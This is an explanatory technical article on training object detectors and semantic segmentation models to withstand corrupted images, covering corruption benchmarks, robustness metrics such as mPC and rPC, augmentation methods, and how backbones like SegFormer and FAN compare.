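# Training object detectors and segmentation models to withstand corrupted images

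## The problem, how it is measured, and where training can intervene

Object detection and image segmentation are computer vision tasks in which a program must locate things in a picture as well as name them. A detector outputs boxes, each with a class ("car", "person") and a confidence score, while a semantic segmentation model outputs a class for every pixel. Researchers call both tasks dense prediction to distinguish them from image classification, which assigns a single label to the whole image. Self-driving cars, surveillance systems and medical imaging all use dense prediction.

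A corruption is a change that degrades an image without changing what it shows, such as sensor noise, blur from camera shake, heavy JPEG compression or fog. People can usually still recognise the scene, but neural networks trained only on clean photographs often cannot. A typical detector loses about half its score on the standard set of corruptions. Much of the research into this weakness, and most of the proposed remedies, concern classifiers. How much of this work carries over to detectors and segmentation models depends a good deal on their design, as does any resulting loss of clean accuracy (the score on the original, uncorrupted test images).

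### Backbone, head and fine-tuning

A dense-prediction model has two main parts, a backbone and a head. The backbone is a large network that turns the image into features, which are grids of numbers. Each number summarises some aspect of one patch of the image. The head is a smaller network that turns the features into boxes or pixel labels. Hardly anyone trains the backbone from scratch. Developers usually start with weights already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They then attach a new head and fine-tune the model, which means training all of it further on the detection or segmentation dataset. They do this because boxes and pixel masks take a lot of work to draw. Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, has only 2,975 training images with high-quality pixel labels.

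Faster R-CNN, which many older robustness experiments use, works in two stages. A small network proposes rectangles that may contain an object, and a second classifies each proposal and adjusts its edges. The backbone is typically a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. A feature pyramid between the backbone and the head combines coarse feature grids, which contain more information about what an object is, with fine ones, which preserve its position. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family skip the proposals and predict boxes directly from the feature grids.

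Segmentation models follow the same plan. Kamann and Rother (2019) used DeepLabv3+ as the reference architecture in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*. The model's backbone feeds a multi-scale module that runs several convolutions in parallel, each with a different spacing between sampling points, so that each covers a different width of the scene. A long-range link carries early, fine-grained features around that module to a decoder, which combines them with the module's output to assign one label to each pixel.

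So a detector is largely a classifier's network with a different output. If the classifier is already robust, some of that robustness might transfer with the weights, or fine-tuning on clean street scenes might remove it.

### Why a corruption can do more harm here

A classifier can use evidence from the entire image. If noise hides a large dog's fur, the classifier can still use the dog's outline and the lawn around it. A detector has no such spare evidence for a pedestrian thirty pixels tall.

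A detector must also locate each object accurately. Predicted boxes are usually judged by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. If a corruption shifts a prediction four pixels right and four down, the IoU is still 0.92 for an object 200 pixels square but falls to 0.62 for one 32 pixels square. The usual detection score averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, of which the large box passes nine and the small one three. Segmentation has the same problem at the edges of regions. For example, if the predicted mask of a lamp post four pixels wide misses one pixel on each side, it loses half its area.

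Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Robust Onion* by testing open-vocabulary detectors, which find objects from a text description instead of a fixed list of classes. They pixelated images from COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, by shrinking each image and enlarging it again. At their severity level 3, an object 32 pixels wide shrinks to four pixels before the enlargement. Objects of at most 32 by 32 pixels, which make up about 42% of the objects in COCO, lost a larger share of their score than objects of 96 by 96 or more. Images with one or two objects stayed easy, but robustness began to fall once an image held more than about three. Overlap between objects made almost no difference, which Pathak and colleagues find counter-intuitive.

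Measured robustness therefore depends heavily on the test set. Only about 10% of objects are that small in ODinW-13, a collection of 13 smaller datasets. Under strong pixelation, the same detectors kept around 60% of their score on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO.

Image corruption does not appear to cause a much larger average loss in detection and segmentation than in classification. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested all three tasks in *Suppress and Diversify*. Their ResNet-50 classifier fell from 75.7% accuracy on ImageNet to 39.2% on the corrupted version, keeping 52% of its accuracy. Faster R-CNN with the same backbone kept 47% of its detection score on COCO, and DeepLabv3+ kept 46% of its segmentation score on Cityscapes. Because these ratios come from different scales and datasets, a gap of a few points between them proves little. The extra harm is easier to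 find in specific cases, above all small objects and crowded scenes, than in the overall mean.

### Four groups of corruptions

The standard corruptions come from ImageNet-C, a benchmark for classifiers that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted its algorithms to images of any size and applied them to three detection datasets to create PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. Each has fifteen corruptions for testing, at five severity levels, and four more for validation.

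| Group | Test corruptions | Validation corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate |

Most of the names are self-explanatory, but a few are not. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of photons in poor light. Impulse noise sets scattered pixel values to their extremes, frosted glass shuffles neighbouring pixels, and the elastic transform stretches and squeezes small patches of the image. Spatter imitates drops of water or mud on the lens.

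The same severity level does different amounts of damage depending on the corruption. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured the damage as peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a lower number means a more heavily altered image. At level 3, Gaussian noise comes out at 15.8 decibels and JPEG compression at 26.7. Some scales are also out of order. The elastic transform, for example, alters the pixels more at level 1 (14.4 decibels) than at level 5 (18.2). It also moves the content of the picture without moving the true boxes, so part of the measured drop in detector performance comes from the mismatch between image and labels.

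The amount by which a corruption changes pixel values is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. Michaelis and colleagues found that it correlated weakly (0.45) with the share of its score that Faster R-CNN retained, so larger changes tended to go with smaller losses. Fog and brightness alter every pixel but leave local structure intact, while impulse noise alters few pixels and severely reduces performance. A mean score over corruptions therefore depends on the particular mix of corruptions chosen, and is a good measure only for comparing models on that mix.

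The segmentation benchmark uses a different set of corruptions from the detection benchmark. Kamann and Rother used sixteen ImageNet-C corruptions and added three more realistic ones: camera noise that is stronger in dark regions, the blur of a real lens, and lens distortion. Twelve of the sixteen are among the fifteen in the detection benchmark, and the other four are those in the right-hand column of the table above. People call both corrupted street datasets Cityscapes-C, but a detection score on one can't be used to predict a segmentation score on the other.

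### AP, mIoU, mPC and rPC

Average precision (AP) is the standard detection score. A predicted box counts as correct at threshold $t$ if its IoU with a true box of the same class, which no other prediction has already claimed, is at least $t$. Now sort all predictions by confidence and accept them one at a time. Precision is the share of accepted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Together they trace a curve $p_t(r)$ of precision against recall, and AP is the area under it, averaged over the ten thresholds and then over the classes:

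$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t \in \{0.50,\,0.55,\,\dots,\,0.95\}} \int_0^1 p_t(r)\,dr$$

PASCAL VOC, an older and easier dataset, uses the threshold 0.50 alone, and its score goes by the name AP50.

For segmentation the standard score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each of the $K$ classes, take the pixels that the model labelled correctly as that class ($TP$), the pixels it wrongly gave to the class ($FP$) and the pixels of the class it missed ($FN$):

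$$\mathrm{mIoU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{TP_k}{TP_k+FP_k+FN_k}$$

A thin, rare class such as "pole" weighs as much here as "road".

Michaelis and colleagues built two further measures on top of these. Let $P_{c,s}$ be the score, AP or mIoU, on test images with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages it over all $N_c$ corruptions and $N_s$ severities, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the clean score:

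$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c,\,s} P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

Fifteen corruptions at five severities make 75 corrupted copies of the test set. For COCO's 5,000 validation images, that is 375,000 images per model, which is one reason some studies use a single severity.

The two measures can point in opposite directions. Here are two invented detectors:

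| | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Detector B | 30 | 18 | 60% |

Detector B retains a larger share of its clean-image performance under corruption, and a paper that reported only rPC could present it as ten points more robust. But it finds fewer objects than A on both clean and corrupted images, so there is no reason to prefer it. In practice, a COCO detector that Michaelis and colleagues trained on stylized images alone gained 15 points of rPC but lost four points of mPC. For this reason, their benchmark ranks models by mPC and uses rPC to distinguish improvement from a better model overall from improvement due to a smaller loss under corruption. A paper that gives only "the drop" (1 − rPC) omits mPC, the most important number.

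Some segmentation papers use a different ratio. Kamann and Rother define the degradation $D = 1 - \mathrm{mIoU}$ and compare a model $f$ with a fixed reference model, one corruption at a time:

$$\mathrm{CD}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s} D_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s} D_{s,c}^{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

A value below 1 means less error than the reference. For noise, the sum includes only the first three severity levels, so the score omits the two harshest levels of the most damaging corruption group.

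*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, measures worst-case performance by taking the lowest score across all corruptions at a given severity instead of the mean. Kamann and Rother's results show why this is useful. GSCNN, the model with the highest clean mIoU in their comparison (80.9 on Cityscapes), still reached 75.9 under brightness changes but only 2.6 under impulse noise. A mean over the two would hide that failure, which matters to anyone whose camera produces impulse noise.

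### How large the losses are

The first systematic measurements of how image corruption affects detection date from 2019, but later papers still refer to them. Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. On corrupted images, its AP fell from 36.3 to 18.2 on COCO and from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. The table shows these results beside measurements that Yang and colleagues made before applying any robustness method and published in August 2026.

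| Measured | Model | Dataset and score | Clean | Corrupted (mPC) | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC, AP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| 2019 | Faster R-CNN | COCO, AP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| 2019 | Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes, AP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| 2026 | Faster R-CNN | COCO, AP | 37.6 | 17.5 | 47% |
| 2026 | YOLOv8s | COCO, AP | 46.1 | 25.5 | 55% |
| 2026 | Mask2Former | Cityscapes, mIoU | 79.3 | 40.8 | 51% |

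YOLOv8s, a small one-stage detector, scores about seven points higher than the older Faster R-CNN on corrupted images. Most of that gain comes from its higher accuracy on clean images. It retains 55% of its clean score under corruption, compared with 50% for Faster R-CNN. Its score on corrupted images is still well below Faster R-CNN's 2019 score on clean images.

Larger and newer models vary widely in robustness. In the pixelation tests of Pathak and colleagues, the largest GLEE detector fell from 61.7 to 51.8 on COCO, keeping 84% of its score. The large version of MM-Grounding-DINO fell from 60.3 to 41.7, and YOLO-World-XL fell from 47.5 to 12.6, about a quarter of its clean score. These figures cover only one corruption, so they are not comparable to an mPC, which averages over many, but they show that a high clean score does not guarantee robustness. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that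 clean scores in both tasks have risen steadily over time with new architectures, while robustness has improved more slowly. Models with higher clean scores do tend to be more robust, but the gap between clean performance and robustness remains wide.

Averaging across corruptions also makes it harder to see which ones lower the score most. Among the DeepLabv3+ variants that Kamann and Rother tested, the one with the best clean score (78.6 mIoU on Cityscapes) still scored 64.1 under motion blur and 68.0 under brightness changes. It scored only 18.8 under snow and 14.9 under Gaussian noise, even with the two harshest noise levels left out.

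Real bad weather lowers accuracy less uniformly than simulated weather does. Michaelis and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on the clear-weather images of BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes. It scored 27.8 AP in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain result is weak evidence of robustness, because many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. A detector trained on daytime images fell from 30.0 AP to 21.5 at night. In segmentation, the usual real-weather test is ACDC, a set of driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness with pixel labels. Yang and colleagues' Mask2Former scored 79.3 mIoU on clean Cityscapes, but on ACDC it scored 63.0 in fog, about 50 in both rain and snow, and 25.5 at night. Some of that drop must come from the different streets rather than the weather.

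A detector may also fail without giving any sign of it. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, found that the performance of YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, declined steadily as image degradation became more severe. They point out that predictions can remain confident while the visual evidence deteriorates, and that a badly degraded image may yield no boxes. Downstream software cannot tell from an empty list of boxes whether the detector failed or the road was empty.

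### What may go into training

The detection benchmark forbids training on its fifteen test corruptions. Researchers who need corrupted images to choose settings use four others: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturate. Michaelis and colleagues argue that no one can foresee every condition a camera will meet, so the benchmark is meant to measure robustness to corruptions that are new to the model. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had earlier found that classifiers trained on one type of distortion did not get better at others, so robustness to familiar distortions does not imply robustness to new ones.

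The rule can be hard to apply because an augmentation can resemble a test corruption without sharing its name. The detection rule also allows tuning on four validation corruptions, which overlap with the sixteen corruptions in Kamann and Rother's segmentation benchmark. A segmentation model tuned on those four and tested on the sixteen has therefore been tuned on part of the test.

### Methods from classification

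A corrupted image can be repaired before the model processes it. Restoration methods tend to work only for the distortion they were designed to fix, as Michaelis and colleagues note, so most research has focused on training the network itself. Six methods from image classification appear repeatedly in this research.

Geirhos and colleagues (2019) created Stylized ImageNet by using a style-transfer algorithm to repaint each ImageNet photograph with the textures and colours of a randomly chosen painting while keeping the outlines. A network trained on these images can no longer rely on texture and has to use shape.

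AugMix (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) sends copies of an image through several short random chains of simple operations, such as rotation, shearing and reducing the number of colours. It then blends the results with one another and with the original. An extra loss term penalises the network when its predictions for the original and two such blends differ.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, randomly alters the weights and internal signals of a network that normally compresses or sharpens pictures, then passes the image through it. The output shows the same object with odd distortions that nobody had to design by hand.

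In adversarial noise training (ANT), from Evgenia Rusak and colleagues (2020), a small second network learns to generate the pixel noise that, at a given strength, most harms the classifier's performance. The classifier trains on images with this noise added, while the generator keeps adjusting to the classifier. The generator draws the noise for each pixel independently, so it learns a distribution of noise rather than a pattern for one image.

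PRIME, by Apostolos Modas and colleagues (2022), also mixes random transformations, but draws them from three broad mathematical families: random filters, smooth spatial warps and random colour changes. This is meant to cover the space of possible corruptions evenly instead of picking from a list of photo-editing operations.

Adversarial training is older and more general. At every step it searches for the small change $\delta$ to the pixels, of size at most $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most, and then trains the weights $\theta$ on the changed image:

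$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Adversarial training was originally designed to defend against deliberate attacks. Kamann and Rother cite work by Ford and colleagues in which it also made classifiers more robust to many ordinary corruptions. It is unclear whether the same is true for detectors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found no correlation between robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions across its 61 detectors, but the worst-case scores were so low that the comparison could show little.

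Some of the six carry over to dense prediction more easily than others. Changing an image's style or adding pixel noise leaves every object in place, so the boxes and masks stay valid, and Michaelis and colleagues could stylize whole detection datasets without new labels. Mixing and warping are harder to adapt. AugMix compares one set of class probabilities per image, but a detector produces hundreds of boxes. Rotating or warping an image leaves the label "dog" correct but moves the dog, so the boxes and masks have to move with it. Blending a street image with a sheared copy of itself makes a car appear faintly in two places, while the labels mark only one.

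### The order of decisions

The choices in building a robust model have a fairly natural order, because the early ones are hard to reverse. The backbone comes first. Pathak and colleagues found that detectors with similar backbones had similar robustness even when nearly everything else about them differed, so a poor choice is difficult to repair later. Next come the starting weights, which can be ordinary ImageNet weights or weights from a classifier already trained for robustness. Starting from a robust classifier is the easiest way to use robustness methods developed for classification, provided that the benefit survives fine-tuning.

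The next place to intervene is the training images. Stylized copies, added corruptions and AugMix-style blends leave the architecture unchanged and add no computation at inference, though they can lengthen training and lower accuracy on clean images.

Training can also perturb the features inside the network, or compute adversarial examples during fine-tuning. The evidence conflicts on where in the network to apply a perturbation. Yang and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 classifier under Gaussian noise and fog, and measured how far each feature moved relative to the change in the pixels. Stable features were common in the early layers and became scarcer with depth. Pathak and colleagues compared the features of clean and pixelated images in transformer backbones, and found that they differed most in the early layers and overlapped more in deeper ones. The two studies used different networks,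 corruptions and measures, so both results may well be right, but neither gives a general rule about which layer to perturb.

Synthetic fog, rain, snow and night scenes come after that, because they help mainly when the builder knows what conditions the camera will face. The final test uses corruptions that did not influence any earlier choice, and its results include clean accuracy alongside mPC. If the model will be used outdoors, the test also includes photographs of real bad weather.

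## Choosing the backbone: SegFormer, other transformers and model size

In segmentation, changing the model can greatly improve robustness, even without any robustness method. DeepLabv3+ with a ResNet-101 backbone scores 77.1 mIoU on clean Cityscapes images and has an mPC of 39.4 on the segmentation version of Cityscapes-C. SegFormer-B5, a transformer introduced in *SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021), scores 82.4 and 65.8. Both models were trained only on clean images, yet SegFormer-B5's lead grows from five points on clean images to 26 on corrupted ones. The models differ in their basic operation, size and training recipe, so this comparison alone can't show which difference matters.

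### The parts of SegFormer

A transformer divides an image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. Its central operation, self-attention, computes three further vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the other token's value flows into the first. With one row per token in the matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

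$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)V$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. A token can therefore draw on any part of the image within a single layer. A convolution combines only a small neighbourhood, with the same weights for every image.

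ViT, the original vision transformer, divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps the same grid of tokens throughout. That grid is fine enough to classify an image but too coarse to outline a lamp post. SegFormer's backbone, which Xie and colleagues call the encoder, has four stages whose tokens are spaced 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart in each direction, with longer vectors on the coarser grids. The head therefore receives both fine and coarse features, much as it would from a convolutional backbone.

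SegFormer uses overlapping patches, which are meant to preserve the continuity of the image. ViT's separate patches break it at every patch border. In SegFormer's first stage, each patch is seven pixels wide and neighbouring patches start four pixels apart. Between later stages, each new token merges a 3 by 3 block of old tokens, and neighbouring blocks start two tokens apart.

Full attention on such a fine grid would take a great deal of computation, because every token interacts with every other. A training crop of 1024 by 1024 pixels produces 65,536 tokens in the first stage, or about 4.3 billion pairs. SegFormer reduces the number of keys and values by a factor of $R$. It concatenates the vectors of $R$ tokens, and a learned linear layer compresses the result into one vector. With $R=64$ in the first stage, each query interacts with 1,024 keys, which leaves about 67 million pairs. The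 complexity falls from $O(N^2)$ to $O(N^2/R)$ for $N$ tokens. Later stages use factors of 16, 4 and 1, so the coarsest grid has full attention.

Self-attention by itself takes no account of where a token lies in the image. ViT solves this by adding a positional encoding, a learned vector for each place in the grid. The grid has a fixed size, so a test image with a different resolution needs interpolated encodings, and accuracy often drops. SegFormer has no positional encoding. Instead, it places a 3 by 3 convolution inside the feed-forward block that follows each attention layer:

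$$x_{\text{out}}=\mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{Conv}_{3\times3}(\mathrm{MLP}(x_{\text{in}})))\big)+x_{\text{in}}$$

Here each MLP is a small network that processes every token separately, and GELU is a smooth non-linear function. The convolution pads the image border with zeros, which gives the network enough information to infer position. Xie and colleagues call the block Mix-FFN.

SegFormer's head is unusually small. One linear layer per stage gives the four feature grids the same vector length. The head then enlarges all four grids to a quarter of the image resolution and stacks them. Another linear layer fuses the stack, and a last one gives each position a score for every class. In SegFormer-B5, the largest of six sizes, the head has 3.3 million of the model's 84.7 million parameters.

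### What the ablations test

An ablation measures how much one part of a model contributes by removing or replacing that part and retraining the model. Xie and colleagues' ablations all measure accuracy on clean images. For corrupted images, they report results only for complete models, so their results do not show which component produces the robustness.

The SegFormer paper describes Mix-FFN as giving "more robust encoders", but the experiment it bases this on changes the image resolution. When the test on Cityscapes moves from 768-pixel windows to the whole image, the score falls from 77.3 to 74.0 mIoU with positional encoding and from 80.5 to 79.8 with Mix-FFN. This is useful to anyone whose cameras have different resolutions, but it doesn't show whether Mix-FFN helps with noise or fog.

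Xie and colleagues also argue that the light head works because the encoder has a large effective receptive field, the area of the image that has a real influence on each output. They attached the same head to several backbones and trained them on ADE20K, a set of varied scenes with 150 classes. The model reached 38.7 mIoU with ResNet-101 and 48.6 with the B3 encoder, which gave it nearly the same number of parameters (about 47 million). The encoder matters far more than the head for clean accuracy. The same may well hold under corruption, but this experiment didn't include corrupted images.

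Indirect evidence from DeepLabv3+ suggests that a wide receptive field is at best part of the explanation for robustness. Kamann and Rother retrained variants of the model on clean images and tested them on corrupted ones. The backbone normally contains atrous convolutions, which leave gaps between their sampling points and so cover a wider area. With an Xception-71 backbone, replacing them with ordinary convolutions lowered the clean score by only 0.7 points, but the average score over four kinds of noise fell from 21.6 to 14.4. That is consistent with a wide receptive field helping. However, the multi-scale module after the backbone also widens the field, and removing it raised the noise average slightly, to 23.8, while lowering the clean score by 4.7 points. On ADE20K, the same architectural changes made hardly any difference to robustness.

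### Clean accuracy, size and the gap between models

Kamann and Rother's main finding was that robustness mostly rises with clean accuracy. The first six rows below show their scores averaged over the segmentation benchmark's sixteen corruptions. The SegFormer row comes from Xie and colleagues, who used the same corruptions and also left out the two harshest noise levels.

| Model | Clean mIoU | mPC | rPC |
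|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNetV2 | 72.0 | 31.8 | 44% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 36.8 | 48% |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 51% |
| DeepLabv3+, Xception-71 | 78.6 | 43.2 | 55% |
| PSPNet | 78.8 | 34.6 | 44% |
| GSCNN | 80.9 | 40.0 | 49% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82.4 | 65.8 | 80% |

Within DeepLabv3+, a better backbone raises both the clean score and the fraction of that score the model keeps on corrupted images. Kamann and Rother contrast this with earlier results for classifiers, where accuracy rose from AlexNet to ResNet while relative robustness barely changed. The pattern is much weaker across different architectures. PSPNet and GSCNN both score higher than the Xception-71 model on clean images but lower on corrupted ones.

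In one variant, Kamann and Rother replaced the multi-scale module with a Dense Prediction Cell, which an automated search had selected for clean accuracy. The Xception-71 model gained 0.2 points on clean images, but its mPC fell from 43.2 to 39.8. They suspect that the search overfitted to clean data. Anyone choosing between two models whose clean scores differ by a few tenths of a point should therefore ignore that difference and test both on corrupted images.

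SegFormer's lead is far from uniform across the four groups of corruptions:

| Group | DeepLabv3+, ResNet-101 | SegFormer-B5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 55.1 | 67.9 | 12.8 |
| Noise | 20.1 | 61.6 | 41.5 |
| Digital | 48.2 | 74.4 | 26.2 |
| Weather | 34.4 | 59.4 | 25.0 |

SegFormer-B5 and DeepLabv3+ differ most under noise, where DeepLabv3+ fails almost completely. Snow and frost are hard for both. Under snow, SegFormer-B5 scores 40.7, far above DeepLabv3+'s 11.9 but only half its own clean score.

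Part of the gap comes from differences in training. Xie and colleagues copied the DeepLabv3+ scores from Kamann and Rother, whose hardware limited them to crops of 513 by 513 pixels and who could not reproduce the published clean results. Xie and colleagues trained SegFormer on crops of 1024 by 1024. In their own comparison on clean images, DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 scores 80.9, which is 3.8 points higher than the version in the corruption test. Across DeepLabv3+ models, each extra clean point comes with about 1.7 more points of mPC. At that rate, a better-trained DeepLabv3+ might gain six or seven points under corruption, which would leave most of the 26-point gap.

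Size doesn't explain the gap either, although it matters within the SegFormer series. In a separate evaluation, which puts B5 slightly above Xie and colleagues' own result, mPC rises from 49.2 for B0 to 66.7 for B5. The clean score rises much less, from 76.2 to 82.4. But even B0, with 3.8 million parameters, is about ten points ahead of DeepLabv3+ with ResNet-101 on corrupted images, even though the DeepLabv3+ model has 62.7 million parameters and a slightly higher clean score.

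*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* supports this on a larger scale. Across its segmentation models, the number of parameters correlated moderately with clean accuracy and more weakly with performance on corrupted images. For its detectors, both correlations were moderate. Architecture mattered more than size in both tasks.

### FAN, and attention that depends on too few tokens

Some transformers are designed for robustness. One such family, fully attentional networks (FAN), combines token attention with channel attention. Token attention is the operation described above, which mixes information between positions in the image. Each token is a list of numbers, and each place in that list is a channel, which may respond to an edge, a colour or part of a wheel. Channel attention weighs the channels against one another, so that the network can strengthen some and suppress others depending on the image.

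In *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023) found that in many layers of FAN and several other transformers, nearly all tokens draw their information from the same few tokens, a weakness they call token overfocusing. Adding Gaussian noise to an image could change this set of favoured tokens entirely, along with everything computed from them. Guo and colleagues propose two remedies, which work separately or together.

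Token-aware average pooling (TAP) blends each token with its neighbours before attention, so that more tokens carry useful information. The size of the neighbourhood varies from token to token. If $\mathrm{Pool}_d$ averages over neighbours spaced $d$ steps apart, and $\mathrm{Pool}_0$ leaves the token unchanged, then

$$\tilde{x}_i=\sum_{d=0}^{K-1} w_{i,d}\,\mathrm{Pool}_d(x)_i$$

A small predictor inside the network computes the weights $w_{i,d}$ for each token $i$. Guo and colleagues use $K=4$ options. Setting the weights separately for each token matters. When they instead applied ordinary 5 by 5 average pooling to every token, FAN became slightly more robust on ImageNet-C but lost 1.2 points of clean accuracy. TAP improved both scores and increased computation by less than one percent.

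The attention diversification loss (ADL) acts on training instead. It penalises the network when different tokens have similar attention patterns. Let $A_i$ be the attention weights of token $i$ over all $N$ tokens. The method first sets every weight below $\tau/N$ to zero, because thousands of tiny weights would otherwise make unrelated patterns appear similar. Uniform attention would give each token a weight of $1/N$, so the chosen threshold, $\tau=2$, keeps only weights at least twice that. For each layer, the loss is the average cosine similarity between the remaining weights $\hat{A}_i$ and their mean $\bar{A}$:

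$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\hat{A}_i\cdot\bar{A}}{\|\hat{A}_i\|\,\|\bar{A}\|}$$

Comparing each token with the mean avoids comparing all pairs. Training adds this term, averaged over the layers, to the usual loss.

Guo and colleagues pretrained the modified FAN on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on Cityscapes with SegFormer's training settings. All scores in the table are mIoU except those in the rPC column. Cityscapes-C refers to the segmentation version.

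| Model | Clean Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C (mPC) | Cityscapes-C (rPC) | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 78.1 | 47.3 | 61% | 56.3 |
| SETR | 79.5 | 63.1 | 79% | 60.2 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 82.4 | 65.8 | 80% | 62.0 |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 82.2 | 67.3 | 82% | 60.6 |
| FAN with TAP | 82.7 | 69.2 | 84% | 62.7 |
| FAN with ADL | 82.4 | 69.4 | 84% | 63.1 |
| FAN with both | 82.9 | 69.7 | 84% | 63.6 |

Both remedies improve robustness without hurting performance on clean images, which is rare among robustness methods. The gain is slightly larger on ACDC's images of real bad weather. Using both improves on ADL alone by only 0.3 points on Cityscapes-C and 0.5 on ACDC, so a builder who wants to make one change could add the loss term and keep the architecture.

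The classifier's improvement also carried over to segmentation. On ImageNet-C, the two remedies together lowered FAN's mean corruption error from 46.1 to 43.7. The error fell most under pixelation, from 53.3 to 46.8, and under Gaussian noise, from 40.1 to 33.9. The modified backbone went through both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the experiment doesn't separate what the network learned on ImageNet from what it learned on street scenes.

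Unmodified FAN is 1.5 points ahead of SegFormer-B5 on synthetic corruptions but 1.4 points behind it in real bad weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found a strong correlation between ACDC scores and the average over synthetic corruptions. Such a correlation helps to separate good models from bad ones, but two models with similar scores can still rank in a different order on the two tests. For an outdoor camera, a lead of one or two points in mPC is therefore a poor reason to prefer one backbone over another.

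Work on the same weakness continued in 2026. Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, trace it to the length of the key vectors. In standard attention, a token with a long key produces large dot products with many queries and so takes up attention across the whole image. Training can reinforce this, because long keys lead to larger updates of the queries that match them, and the reverse. QUEST scales every key to length one but leaves the queries alone:

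$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\big(Q\bar{K}^{\top}\big)$$

With QUEST, a key's direction determines which queries it matches, and a query's length determines how narrowly it concentrates its attention. In ViT-Tiny, a small ImageNet classifier, QUEST raised clean accuracy from 72.6% to 73.4% and lowered the corruption error from 55.7 to 55.0, averaged over three training runs. Scaling both queries and keys, a common way to stabilise large transformers, made the corruption error worse. The gain from QUEST is small and was measured on classification, so QUEST is less proven for segmentation than TAP or ADL.

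### Backbones and heads in detectors

The most informative comparison for detectors is still an old one by Michaelis and colleagues, who kept the Faster R-CNN head and changed the backbone, then kept ResNet-50 and changed the head. ResNeXt-101 in the table is a wider relative of ResNet-101, and Cascade R-CNN refines each box through a series of heads instead of one. All scores are AP on COCO and its corrupted version.

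| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (64x4d) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 57% |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 35.6 | 17.8 | 50% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 50% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50% |

The detector in the last row and Faster R-CNN on ResNeXt-101 are practically equal on clean images, but Faster R-CNN, which has the better backbone, is 2.7 points ahead on corrupted ones. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101 gained 5.0 points of clean AP and 5.2 points of mPC, so the whole improvement carried over to corrupted images. The more elaborate head gained 4.9 points of clean AP, but only about half that in mPC.

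A better head is still useful, since Cascade Mask R-CNN finds more objects in corrupted images than plain Faster R-CNN. However, Cascade Mask R-CNN doesn't keep a larger share of its clean-image score, which Michaelis and colleagues attribute to the head being unable to recover information that the backbone has already lost. The one detector in their test with a much higher rPC, Hybrid Task Cascade at 65%, combined a stronger backbone, a new head and extra training data, so its result doesn't show whether the head contributed.

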